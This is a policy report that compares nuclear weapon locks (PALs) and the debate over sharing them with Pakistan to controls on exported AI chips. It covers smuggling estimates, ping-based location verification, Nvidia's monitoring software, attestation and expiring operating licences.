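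In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war. Each promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against unauthorised use, as it thought necessary. This was much easier to accept than a foreign device, since neither side had to show the other anything. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites cooperation with the Soviet Union on PALs as a precedent for making a competitor's AI safer, but "cooperation" is a generous description because the Soviets seem to have declined the American offer.

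France was more receptive. In the early 1970s American scientists began highly secret talks with French scientists to help France improve its warheads. They got round the legal bans on such help by using a method called "negative guidance", or "20 questions", in which the French described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track.

In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the method could convey a great deal to scientists who asked good questions. How much of this help concerned locks is unclear, because Sanger and Broad describe help with warheads in general, though they do so in a passage about sharing safeguards. France had a reason to want better control. By one account, when French generals in Algeria rebelled against Charles de Gaulle, his government ordered the detonation of a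 test device there to keep the army from taking it.

### The case for locking a rival's weapons

Harold Agnew, whose visit to a German airbase had helped start the American programme, was still arguing for locks 47 years later. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told the Times, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples. He thought the government's reluctance to share the technology was making the world more dangerous.

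He argues that a country gains when its rival's weapons are locked, so the case for sharing locks doesn't depend on goodwill. If a rogue officer or a thief fires a Pakistani weapon, the victims may be Indian or American, and the retaliation may kill people who had no part in the decision. On this view, every country with nuclear weapons should have locks on them.

The country offering a lock and the country receiving it want different things from it. The United States wanted Pakistan's bombs never to go off without authority, but had no interest in making sure that they always worked. Pakistan had built them to deter India, so it needed them to work. A Pakistani general could reasonably suspect that an American designer would always put preventing unauthorized use ahead of making sure the bombs worked when ordered.

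In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided against sharing PALs with China because its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and teach the Chinese how American systems worked. The United States and Russia, by contrast, both declassified warhead information after the Cold War so that they could exchange advice on safety and security more quickly. Both already had large, sophisticated arsenals, and presumably had less to learn from each other than China had to learn from the United States.

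A third objection was that help might look like approval. When Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade it to give them up. Offering locks would have suggested that Pakistan would keep its weapons, and that any country that tested a bomb could expect American assistance. By 2001 the Bush administration had abandoned that hope, so the objection was weaker in Pakistan's case. It still applied to other countries. Steve Coll, who had reported on the programme for the New Yorker, said some officials feared that bending the non-proliferation rules for Pakistan would reduce their leverage over Iran.

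A lock might also change how its new owner deployed its weapons. The US Congressional Research Service (CRS) listed a possible conflict between threat reduction and nuclear deterrence among the constraints on helping India and Pakistan. Locks could create such a conflict. In NATO they were supposed to make it safer to disperse weapons, and a Pakistani government that trusted its locks might likewise send more weapons to more places in a crisis. It would then be relying on the locks to offset a risk it might not have taken without them.

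### Pakistan after September 2001

The question became urgent when the United States prepared to invade Afghanistan, because officials feared that the Taliban would go looking for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pervez Musharraf, the general who had taken power in a 1999 coup, later wrote that the Americans doubted he would stay in power and doubted Pakistan could protect its arsenal. Many nuclear experts in the American government considered that arsenal among the most vulnerable in the world to terrorist groups and wanted to offer Pakistan PALs.

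A lock could not have put Pakistan's nuclear weapons under civilian control, as it did in the United States, while a general was president. Slocombe mentions Pakistan as a country where the military and political leadership were closely intertwined. A code held by the president would still have protected the weapons against thieves and disobedient officers, which was enough for the Americans who worried about terrorists.

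Lawyers and officials at the State Department and elsewhere opposed the idea. A legal analysis found that aiding Pakistan's weapons programme, even with protective gear, would violate both international and American law.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons. The recognised powers are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Pakistan tested its weapons later, so under the treaty it counts as a state without nuclear weapons. Pakistan has never joined the treaty, but the ban still applies to American help because the United States is bound by it.

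Whether a lock counts as help is debatable. It makes a bomb harder to use and doesn't help build one, but it arguably makes the finished weapon better. George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty as a government lawyer, thought its text was unclear on this. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) reports that he was nonetheless "reasonably confident" that other American laws and international agreements would prohibit such assistance. Agnew called the objection that the technology was classified "nonsense".

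In practice, according to CJR, officials refused to share equipment that had no use outside a weapon. They could often share radiation detectors and fencing, because hospitals and factories might buy them too. A PAL has no other use, so it was forbidden even though its purpose was safety. The rule perversely kept the United States from supplying the safeguards most closely fitted to the weapon.

The administration therefore spent almost $100 million over six years on other security measures. It sent helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, trained Pakistani personnel in the United States, and paid for a training centre in Pakistan that was still far from complete in 2007. Much of the money went on fences, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material. This was slightly less than one per cent of known American aid to Pakistan in the period.

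### Conflicting reports about what Pakistan received

In a post titled *No PALs For Paks* (2007), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis took the Times report as settling that the United States had not shared PAL technology with Pakistan. But NBC had reported in February 2004 that American money was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes". On 6 November 2007, twelve days before the Times report, NBC producer Robert Windrem wrote that the United States had provided technology and training in 2003 so that Pakistani scientists could develop PALs.

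Windrem told CJR that the disagreement was largely semantic. He said American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of the mechanics and logic of the locks, and a former senior CIA official had recently confirmed to him that the assistance took place. He saw little difference between sharing ideas and sharing devices, because any country able to build a nuclear weapon could easily make a PAL.

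Windrem was defending his own story, and his sources were anonymous, as most of the Times's were. Still, the two accounts can largely be reconciled. The Times reported that the administration had decided it could not share the system, but the phrase its officials used, about ideas but not technologies, is consistent with a conversation about principles. Most likely, no American lock went to Pakistan but some advice did. If so, the advice may have been illegal, which would explain why nobody wanted to describe it precisely.

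But Windrem probably dismissed the difference between sharing ideas and sharing devices too quickly. Sandia's engineers needed years to turn a simple coded switch into a lock they trusted, and they relied on teams of colleagues who tried to defeat their work. A country that received only the principles would have to find the flaws in its designs itself.

### The fear of a hidden switch

Even without the legal obstacle, Pakistan might have refused. According to Sanger and Broad, the Pakistanis suspected that American technology in their warheads could include a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off. Chinese officials have since voiced a similar suspicion about American AI chips. The Times quoted no Pakistani who voiced the suspicion about the locks, but it described a wider belief in Pakistan's military that the programme's real purpose was to learn how to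 find the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it.

Pakistan's public statements were consistent with that belief. Musharraf said in an interview that his country allowed no foreign intrusion in its facilities. After the Times report, the Foreign Office called it distorted and exaggerated and said that Pakistan's "red lines" on nuclear cooperation had always been clear, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). Musharraf also faced violent anti-American opposition at home. A government known to have put American devices in its bombs would have had trouble convincing its public, or India, that it still controlled the weapons.

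The suspicion was plausible because the later American locks already accepted codes that disabled a weapon, and a buyer might wonder whether the supplier had kept such a code for itself. Perhaps the Americans would never have done this, and they would have struggled to get a signal to a weapon in a Pakistani vault. But the consequences of misplaced trust would have been very serious, because Pakistan might have discovered the code only when its deterrent failed in a war.

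Testing the lock would not have ruled out a hidden code, because the lock would behave normally until someone entered it. If the code had twelve digits, like the codes of the most advanced American locks, there would be a trillion possibilities, and testing one every second would take almost 32,000 years. If the lock disabled itself after a few wrong entries, testers could not search for the code this way at all.

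The receiver therefore has to inspect the inside of the locks, which requires the full design, engineers who can understand it, and a way to check that the locks match the drawings. It could take a few apart, but a sample can miss a problem. If a supplier had altered five locks in a shipment of fifty, opening ten at random would find at least one altered lock about 69 per cent of the time. A careful buyer would want to open more, or make the locks itself.

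### Why secrecy gets in the way

American locks were protected from thieves by features such as their place deep inside the weapon. These features would also make it hard for a country that bought the locks to check what it had bought, and secrecy about the design made this harder still. In theory, a good lock should remain secure even when its design is known, as long as the code is secret. By 1987 American specialists believed that their best locks met this standard. If they were right, showing Pakistan the drawings would not have made American weapons much easier to steal and use.

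But officials had other reasons to keep the drawings secret. A lock buried in the arming system may reveal something about the warhead around it, which was the fear in China's case. The specialists might also have been wrong, and a leaked drawing could then help a terrorist group that had stolen an American bomb. Such a group would gain far more from the drawing than a government that already had its own bombs.

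Secrecy was a problem for both governments. To fit a lock deep inside a Pakistani warhead, American engineers would have had to know a good deal about the warhead, but Pakistan would not even reveal where its weapons were or how much bomb-grade fuel it was making. So Pakistan could not safely accept a sealed American lock, and neither government wanted to show the other enough to make an open one work.

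Publishing a lock's design could ease the receiver's fear of a hidden foreign switch, and some researchers propose this for chip controls under a future treaty. Lewis recalled that a friend had argued in 1999, after Musharraf's coup, for declassifying basic information about PALs. The receiver could also build its own lock with general advice, as the French method would have allowed. Pakistan is believed to have developed its own version of the PAL. A home-made lock largely removes the fear of a foreign switch, though its makers may have less experience of what can go wrong.

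It also prevents the giver from knowing whether the lock works well or whether anyone has turned it on. American officials had this problem even with ordinary equipment, because the Pakistanis were often reluctant to show them how or where they were using it. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former official who had worked on the programme told the Times.

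## Checking where exported AI chips are

American officials who sent Pakistan security equipment could not always find out where it had gone. They have the same problem with AI chips, which a buyer can resell or ship onward soon after they arrive. Location verification, which addresses this problem, is the chip control closest to adoption. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification compulsory. In November Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told some of its foreign customers to install software that performs a form of location verification.

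### Estimates of smuggling into China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The research group Epoch AI gives a similar central estimate of 466,000 in *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a wide 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

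Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the first estimate, its researchers collected public allegations that chips had been diverted from legal trade, discounted them because some are probably false or exaggerated, and scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles. They assumed that 2024 had between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

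Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI also expressed its results in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and 1.6 million would be more than half.

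The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. For example, if publicly known cases account for 200,000 H100-equivalents that reached China, the total would be 250,000 if investigators have seen 80 per cent of the trade and 2 million if they have seen 10 per cent.

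The known cases also add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up almost nine-tenths of that. One is a criminal case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other rests on a discrepancy in the records of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. This doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China, but a working location check might have shown whether they did.

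Epoch AI compared its results with two earlier estimates, one from CNAS and one from an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Used the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) |
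| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |

The central figures for the two years don't add up exactly to the totals because they are medians of lopsided ranges. The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on the CNAS method. An error in CNAS's assumptions about Chinese sellers could have affected all three estimates.

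*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the investigative non-profit C4ADS, traces the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Its evidence comes from Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records, so it doesn't depend on a model. Large-scale smuggling is therefore well established, even though the total could be half or twice the usual figure.

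### How a ping sets a maximum distance

Ping-based location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. It needs a chip with its own secret cryptographic key, which recent AI chips already have, and a trusted server, often called a landmark, at a known place. A check has four steps.

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
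2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The signature ties the timing to one particular chip, since otherwise any computer near the server could reply. The calculation in the last step is short:

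*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance from the server to the chip, *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time. The time is halved because the signal travels to the chip and back.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 6 milliseconds later. The signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 200 × 3 = 600 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China, whose southern coast is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Any reply within about 20 milliseconds would rule China out. A very cautious official might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond, and conclude only that the chip was within 900 kilometres.

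Real replies take longer than the formula's ideal because cables rarely run straight, equipment along the way adds delay, and the chip needs a moment to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the calculated limit, which remains correct but rules out fewer places. A slow reply means the server can't confirm that the chip is nearby, but it doesn't show that the chip has moved. If a line is busy, the server can try again and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time.

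One can narrow down the chip's location further by assuming that the network is as slow as usual. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which each kilometre takes 0.03 milliseconds, six times as long as light needs in fibre. A 6-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 100 kilometres instead of 600. The difference matters to an enforcement agency because the 600-kilometre limit is set by physics, while the 100-kilometre figure is an estimate that would be wrong if the line were faster than usual.

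The measurement is harder near borders. If a data centre is 100 kilometres from a country where the chip isn't allowed, even a server in the next room must get a reply within 1 millisecond to show that the chip hasn't crossed the border. Singapore is an easy case because it is far from China, but places near the Chinese border would need servers close to the chips and very quick replies.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often don't penetrate the walls of data centres, and that GPS is not secure enough against someone who wants to give a false position. Another approach is to have machines confirm that they are still beside the machines they shipped with. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* said a smuggler would then have to move the whole "neighborhood".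 This check would reveal a few chips leaving a large cluster, but not where the cluster was.

Strictly speaking, the server locates the key rather than the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, and report re-identifying GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. It is much harder to know whether this would work across hundreds of thousands of chips of different ages and at different temperatures.

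### The Georgetown study

The most systematic comparison of ways to locate chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in 2026 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explained its findings in his interview with Tavenner.

The study covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. The three main types of geolocation are GPS, which uses satellites; topology-based methods, which infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to; and ping-based methods, which infer it from signal timing. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls,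 at first let companies use any method that met all four criteria.

Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met every criterion. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. This test is demanding because failing a single criterion rules a method out. Avellar and Grunewald, who rated methods for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used a looser test. They argued that a check can be worth having even if people sometimes evade it, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive.

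| Method | Does it meet all four CSET criteria? | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Inspection by mail | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated |
| GPS | No | Not rated |
| Topology-based geolocation | No | Not rated |
| Ping-based verification | Yes | High |

The two groups disagree most about inspection by mail. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. An owner who had already moved the chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald don't think this would burden honest owners much, since data centres replace broken GPUs anyway. One study of 1,056 GPUs found that operators physically replaced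 about 0.45 per cent of them a year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could tell a genuine chip from a substitute, which is presumably part of why the Georgetown researchers have doubts about security.

The Georgetown team then compared the cost of the two methods that had passed. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost in each scenario and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

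The result is so one-sided because an inspector has to travel to every site, whereas a server can send another ping for almost nothing. The number of scenarios is less impressive than it sounds, because all ten million runs share the model's basic structure. They can show that the conclusion holds for many different input values, but if the structure overstates how trustworthy a successful ping is against a determined smuggler, every run will contain the same mistake.

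Cost per chip found also leaves out what an inspector can see but a timing signal can't show, such as an empty building. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine a ping-based system with a small number of physical visits. Feldgoise thought visits would be especially useful for following up suspicions. Inspections have weaknesses too. Prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers deceived inspectors.

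Feldgoise considered pings the best option available but said they had "serious limitations". Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on getting round them. Some smugglers might give up as a result, but he called the size of that effect unknowable. He did not expect enforcement to stop smuggling altogether, and said the aim was to find and break up the large rings.

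### The earlier IAPS proposal

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne had argued for timing over GPS two years earlier, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), on much the same grounds. They wanted a method that would work even if owners had strong reasons to fake a chip's location. Regulators would use the results to look for stolen or missing chips and to decide where to send investigators.

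Brass and Aarne estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop, and that a network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Even the higher figure is less than 3 per cent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year. IAPS expected chip makers to pay, and the sums are trivial for them. However, these estimates cover only taking the measurements, not investigating chips that fail the location check.

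The 2024 proposal would not have let a government monitor chips unilaterally. In the 2026 version, likewise, BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check with the nearest landmark. An owner could refuse, but refusing would attract attention. Brass and Aarne wrote that if chips later gained other controls, a regulator might respond to a chip in the wrong place by slowing it or locking it remotely. Location verification would then be part of a system much closer to a weapon lock.

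rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an export rule that predates Congress's interest in location checks. Under the rule, certain foreign data-centre operators could get approval only if they could verify that their chips had not left the country. The rule listed delay-based verification as one way to do so.

By September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald could report that someone had built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. They noted that a chip must be installed, powered and connected before it can respond, so it can't be located during shipping and storage, when much diversion takes place. They also acknowledged that determined adversaries might distort the timings or compromise the trusted servers. They suggested placing landmarks densely around the highest-risk places and keeping a central register of which chip belongs where.

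The register may be the more important of these remedies, because a measured distance is useful only if someone knows how far away the chip should be. The register would also help with chips that never respond, since an official could see which ones were overdue.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to end up in China. Such trackers work in transit, when pings are useless. But they only follow the box, and officials have to pick the right boxes beforehand.

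### Nvidia's monitoring software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its programmes for complying with export controls. The main change for customers is that "neoclouds" outside the United States must now use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for monitoring GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia had confirmed before this requirement that it was developing a way to verify its chips' locations from communication delays between the chips and servers that it runs.

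According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It uses signal delays and telemetry, the information a server reports about itself, to judge whether chips are in their authorised locations. In the Georgetown study's terms, it is partly an inventory management tool, a type that failed on security, and partly a ping-based check, a type that passed. Both kinds of data are useful if a customer is honest, but the timing deserves much more weight if the customer is not, because it depends less on what the customer's own machines report.

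The software can show that a particular chip is running, connected and plausibly where Nvidia's records place it. It can't do this for a chip that has never reported, and anyone who had smuggled chips into China would be unlikely to install it. Nvidia would therefore have to look for chips it had sold that didn't appear in the system. If it sold a company 10,000 GPUs and only 7,000 appeared, it could ask about the other 3,000, which might be broken, in a warehouse waiting for a power connection, or in another country. The comparison that raised doubts about Megaspeed worked this way, but it required Nvidia to catalogue equipment site by site, whereas software could repeat the comparison every day.

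So far the system covers only about 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China in two years. The requirement should increase coverage, but it applies only to neoclouds, and Kondi also traced chips through universities and trading companies.

Nvidia is also checking up on its own customers. It knows its chips better than any regulator, and it has a strong commercial interest in showing that legal exports aren't diverted, but a more mixed interest in discovering that a large buyer is a smuggler. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new head of compliance will answer to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, which may help. Nvidia made the announcement in the week when Huang was due to testify before Congress, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export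 control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026). The software's value to the government will depend on how much information Nvidia passes on and how quickly.

Knowing exactly where a chip is would not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. Epoch AI left such chips out of its smuggling estimates and noted in April 2026 that Chinese customers could generally rent computing power abroad without breaking the rules.

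The Commerce Department has since tightened them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule issued in November that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Nvidia said it would apply the department's new rules on remote access worldwide. To enforce rules like these, officials need information about a data centre's customers that they can't get by timing a signal.

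### False alarms and a small agency

BIS has few people to handle the results of any compulsory system. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as so constrained that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Avellar and Grunewald add that BIS's technology is outdated and that even the larger budget requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall.

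Even a low rate of false alarms could overwhelm investigators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that BIS checks a million exported chips once, and that smugglers have moved 1,000 of them. The check flags 90 per cent of the moved chips but also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. That produces 900 true alarms and 4,995 false ones (0.005 × 999,000), so only about 15 per cent of the alarms are real. If the agency can investigate 500 alarms a year, it will need nearly twelve years to investigate them all. Checking every week would produce about 260,000 false alarms a year.

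The obvious remedy is to test again. If errors were random and independent, and BIS acted only when a chip failed three times in a row, the false-alarm rate would fall from 0.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent cubed, or about one in eight million. A million chips would then produce about one false alarm every eight rounds.

But many errors would not be independent. If a telephone company reroutes a cable, replies from a whole data centre may slow down and stay slow, and every chip there will fail every test. Retesting can correct errors caused by brief congestion, but not those caused by a lasting delay like this.

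Errors of this kind are easier to investigate because they come in groups. Suppose the million chips are in 200 data centres with 5,000 chips each. If every false alarm came from a fault that affected a whole building, an error rate of 0.5 per cent would mean one building per round. BIS would receive 5,000 alarms, but a single telephone call or visit might explain them all. The agency's workload therefore depends less on the error rate than on whether it treats each chip or each site as a case.

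Treating each site as a case would suit the goal Feldgoise described. If a smuggling ring diverted thousands of chips from one data centre, a large group of chips would fail together or stop responding. The loss of a few dozen chips to a small trader would be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults. Journalists have found many small traders in China, but most of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases came from two very large cases. If undetected smuggling follows the same pattern, BIS could ignore most isolated failures and still investigate the diversion of most smuggled computing power.

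## Attestation and operating licences on AI chips

A failed location check gives an export-control agency a lead, but the chip keeps working during the investigation. Attestation and operating licences would give officials more influence inside the data centre. Commercial products already offer attestation, but operating licences, the chip control most like a weapon lock, are still mostly proposals.

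### How a chip proves what it is running

Cloud computing created the demand for attestation. A company that rents a server has to trust the firm that runs it, whose staff could in principle read anything on the machine. Chip makers therefore developed the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's operator. Before sending secrets to this environment, the customer wants to check that it is genuine and holds the right software. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how this check, called attestation, works. It has four steps, slightly simplified here.

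1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a unique secret key in the chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the software at all. The record of these hashes is called the measurement.
3. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip replies with a signed report that contains this number and the measurement.
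4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the one that approved software would produce.

The random number stops an owner from reusing an old report. Nvidia runs a service that performs the fourth step for its customers, using a reference file of known-good values. According to Nvidia, the check typically happens once, at start-up. The customer can then release the keys that decrypt its AI model, and the check does not slow the work that follows.

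A regulator could use the same steps. An AI company might prove that its servers run only an approved model with safety filters, without revealing its users' conversations. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use similar methods to convince users that their data stays private, so the technology doesn't depend on regulators' funding.

A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is any good. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly that program. The measurement may also leave out a setting that changes how the program behaves, which Gloria Z thinks is perhaps the most likely way for such a scheme to fail.

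Commercial customers share those problems, but they care only about their own sealed environment, while a regulator also needs to know what the rest of the machine is doing. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose owner hides 1 per cent of the capacity. Those 100 GPUs would together perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Honest reports covering 99 per cent of the building could therefore miss a forbidden training run. She suggests also metering power and network traffic, and re-running a random sample of the declared work.

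The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, since anyone who controls the keys that certify chips could produce a valid report for a chip that doesn't exist. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people with physical access to the hardware can defeat attestation. A cloud company can reduce that danger with cameras and locked cages, but these would give a treaty verifier less protection because the party under inspection owns the cages.

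### A permission that expires

The idea of an operating licence for AI chips came from two American studies published in January 2024. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and it had a current licence, where the rules required one. Because the firmware had to be current, the manufacturer could force owners to install a fix whenever someone found a flaw in the lock. CNAS compared the licence to a product key for commercial software.

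The other study came from Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, who called their version offline licensing. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a GPU under this scheme would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence ran out. A one-day job would then take more than three months. The RAND team cited Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent, which lets customers pay to switch on features already built into their processors.

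Both designs use a permission that expires, because the owner controls which signals reach the chip and could block a command to stop. If the owner cuts the chip off from fresh permission, it stops when its current permission expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes in detail how renewal could work.

1. A small circuit in the chip generates a long random number and sends it to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
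2. If the issuer agrees to renew, it signs the number with its private key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature, using a public key built into the chip, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each authorised operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The owner can't reuse a licence or transfer it to another chip, because it is valid only for one random number. The allowance is measured in operations, so how long it lasts depends on use. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so an allowance of 6 × 10²⁰ would last about a week at full speed and two weeks at half speed. The chip doesn't need to be online, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that someone could deliver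 the licence on a physical drive.

An issuer may also want a milder penalty than stopping the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a paper by Princeton engineers, reports that restricting one part of a GPU's memory system to an eighth of its capacity could cut performance by up to 80 per cent, but its evidence comes only from simulation.

### Flexible guarantees

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had the original idea. He wanted chips to enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, without reporting to anyone, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. FlexHEG's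 backers believed they could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

In April 2025 Dalrymple and three co-authors published a more modest version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. They had concluded that much of the original vision was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't observe whether its user means harm. No one could justify trusting an enclosure completely before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and would need a register of owners and locations. These requirements meant abandoning the promise of perfect privacy.

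The revised design keeps the tamper-proof enclosure and the separate "guarantee processor", through which everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass, but makes enforcing rules optional. An owner could use the processor only to prove claims, such as how much computation had gone into a model. An owner could also make a binding commitment, a rule that even the owner cannot lift for a set period. Alternatively, one or more governments could set the rules and require a licence. The processor might have to install a firmware update every three months or so, and would block the chip if it did not.

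Progress towards a working device has been slow. According to the LessWrong post *can hardware save us from software*, developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders that month, but no projects were active when the post was written. In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEGs as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

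### What current chips can do

| Capability | Position in 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in key, checked start-up and signed reports | On sale since Nvidia's H100 | Reliable protection against an owner with physical access |
| Sealed environments spanning several GPUs | In commercial use on some servers | Coverage of clusters with thousands of chips |
| Counting operations | Performance counters exist | Counters designed to resist tampering |
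| Licence enforced by firmware | Possibly feasible on existing chips | Security against states |
| Licence circuits spread through the chip | Detailed design on paper | New silicon |
| Guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Early demonstration | New hardware and years of testing |

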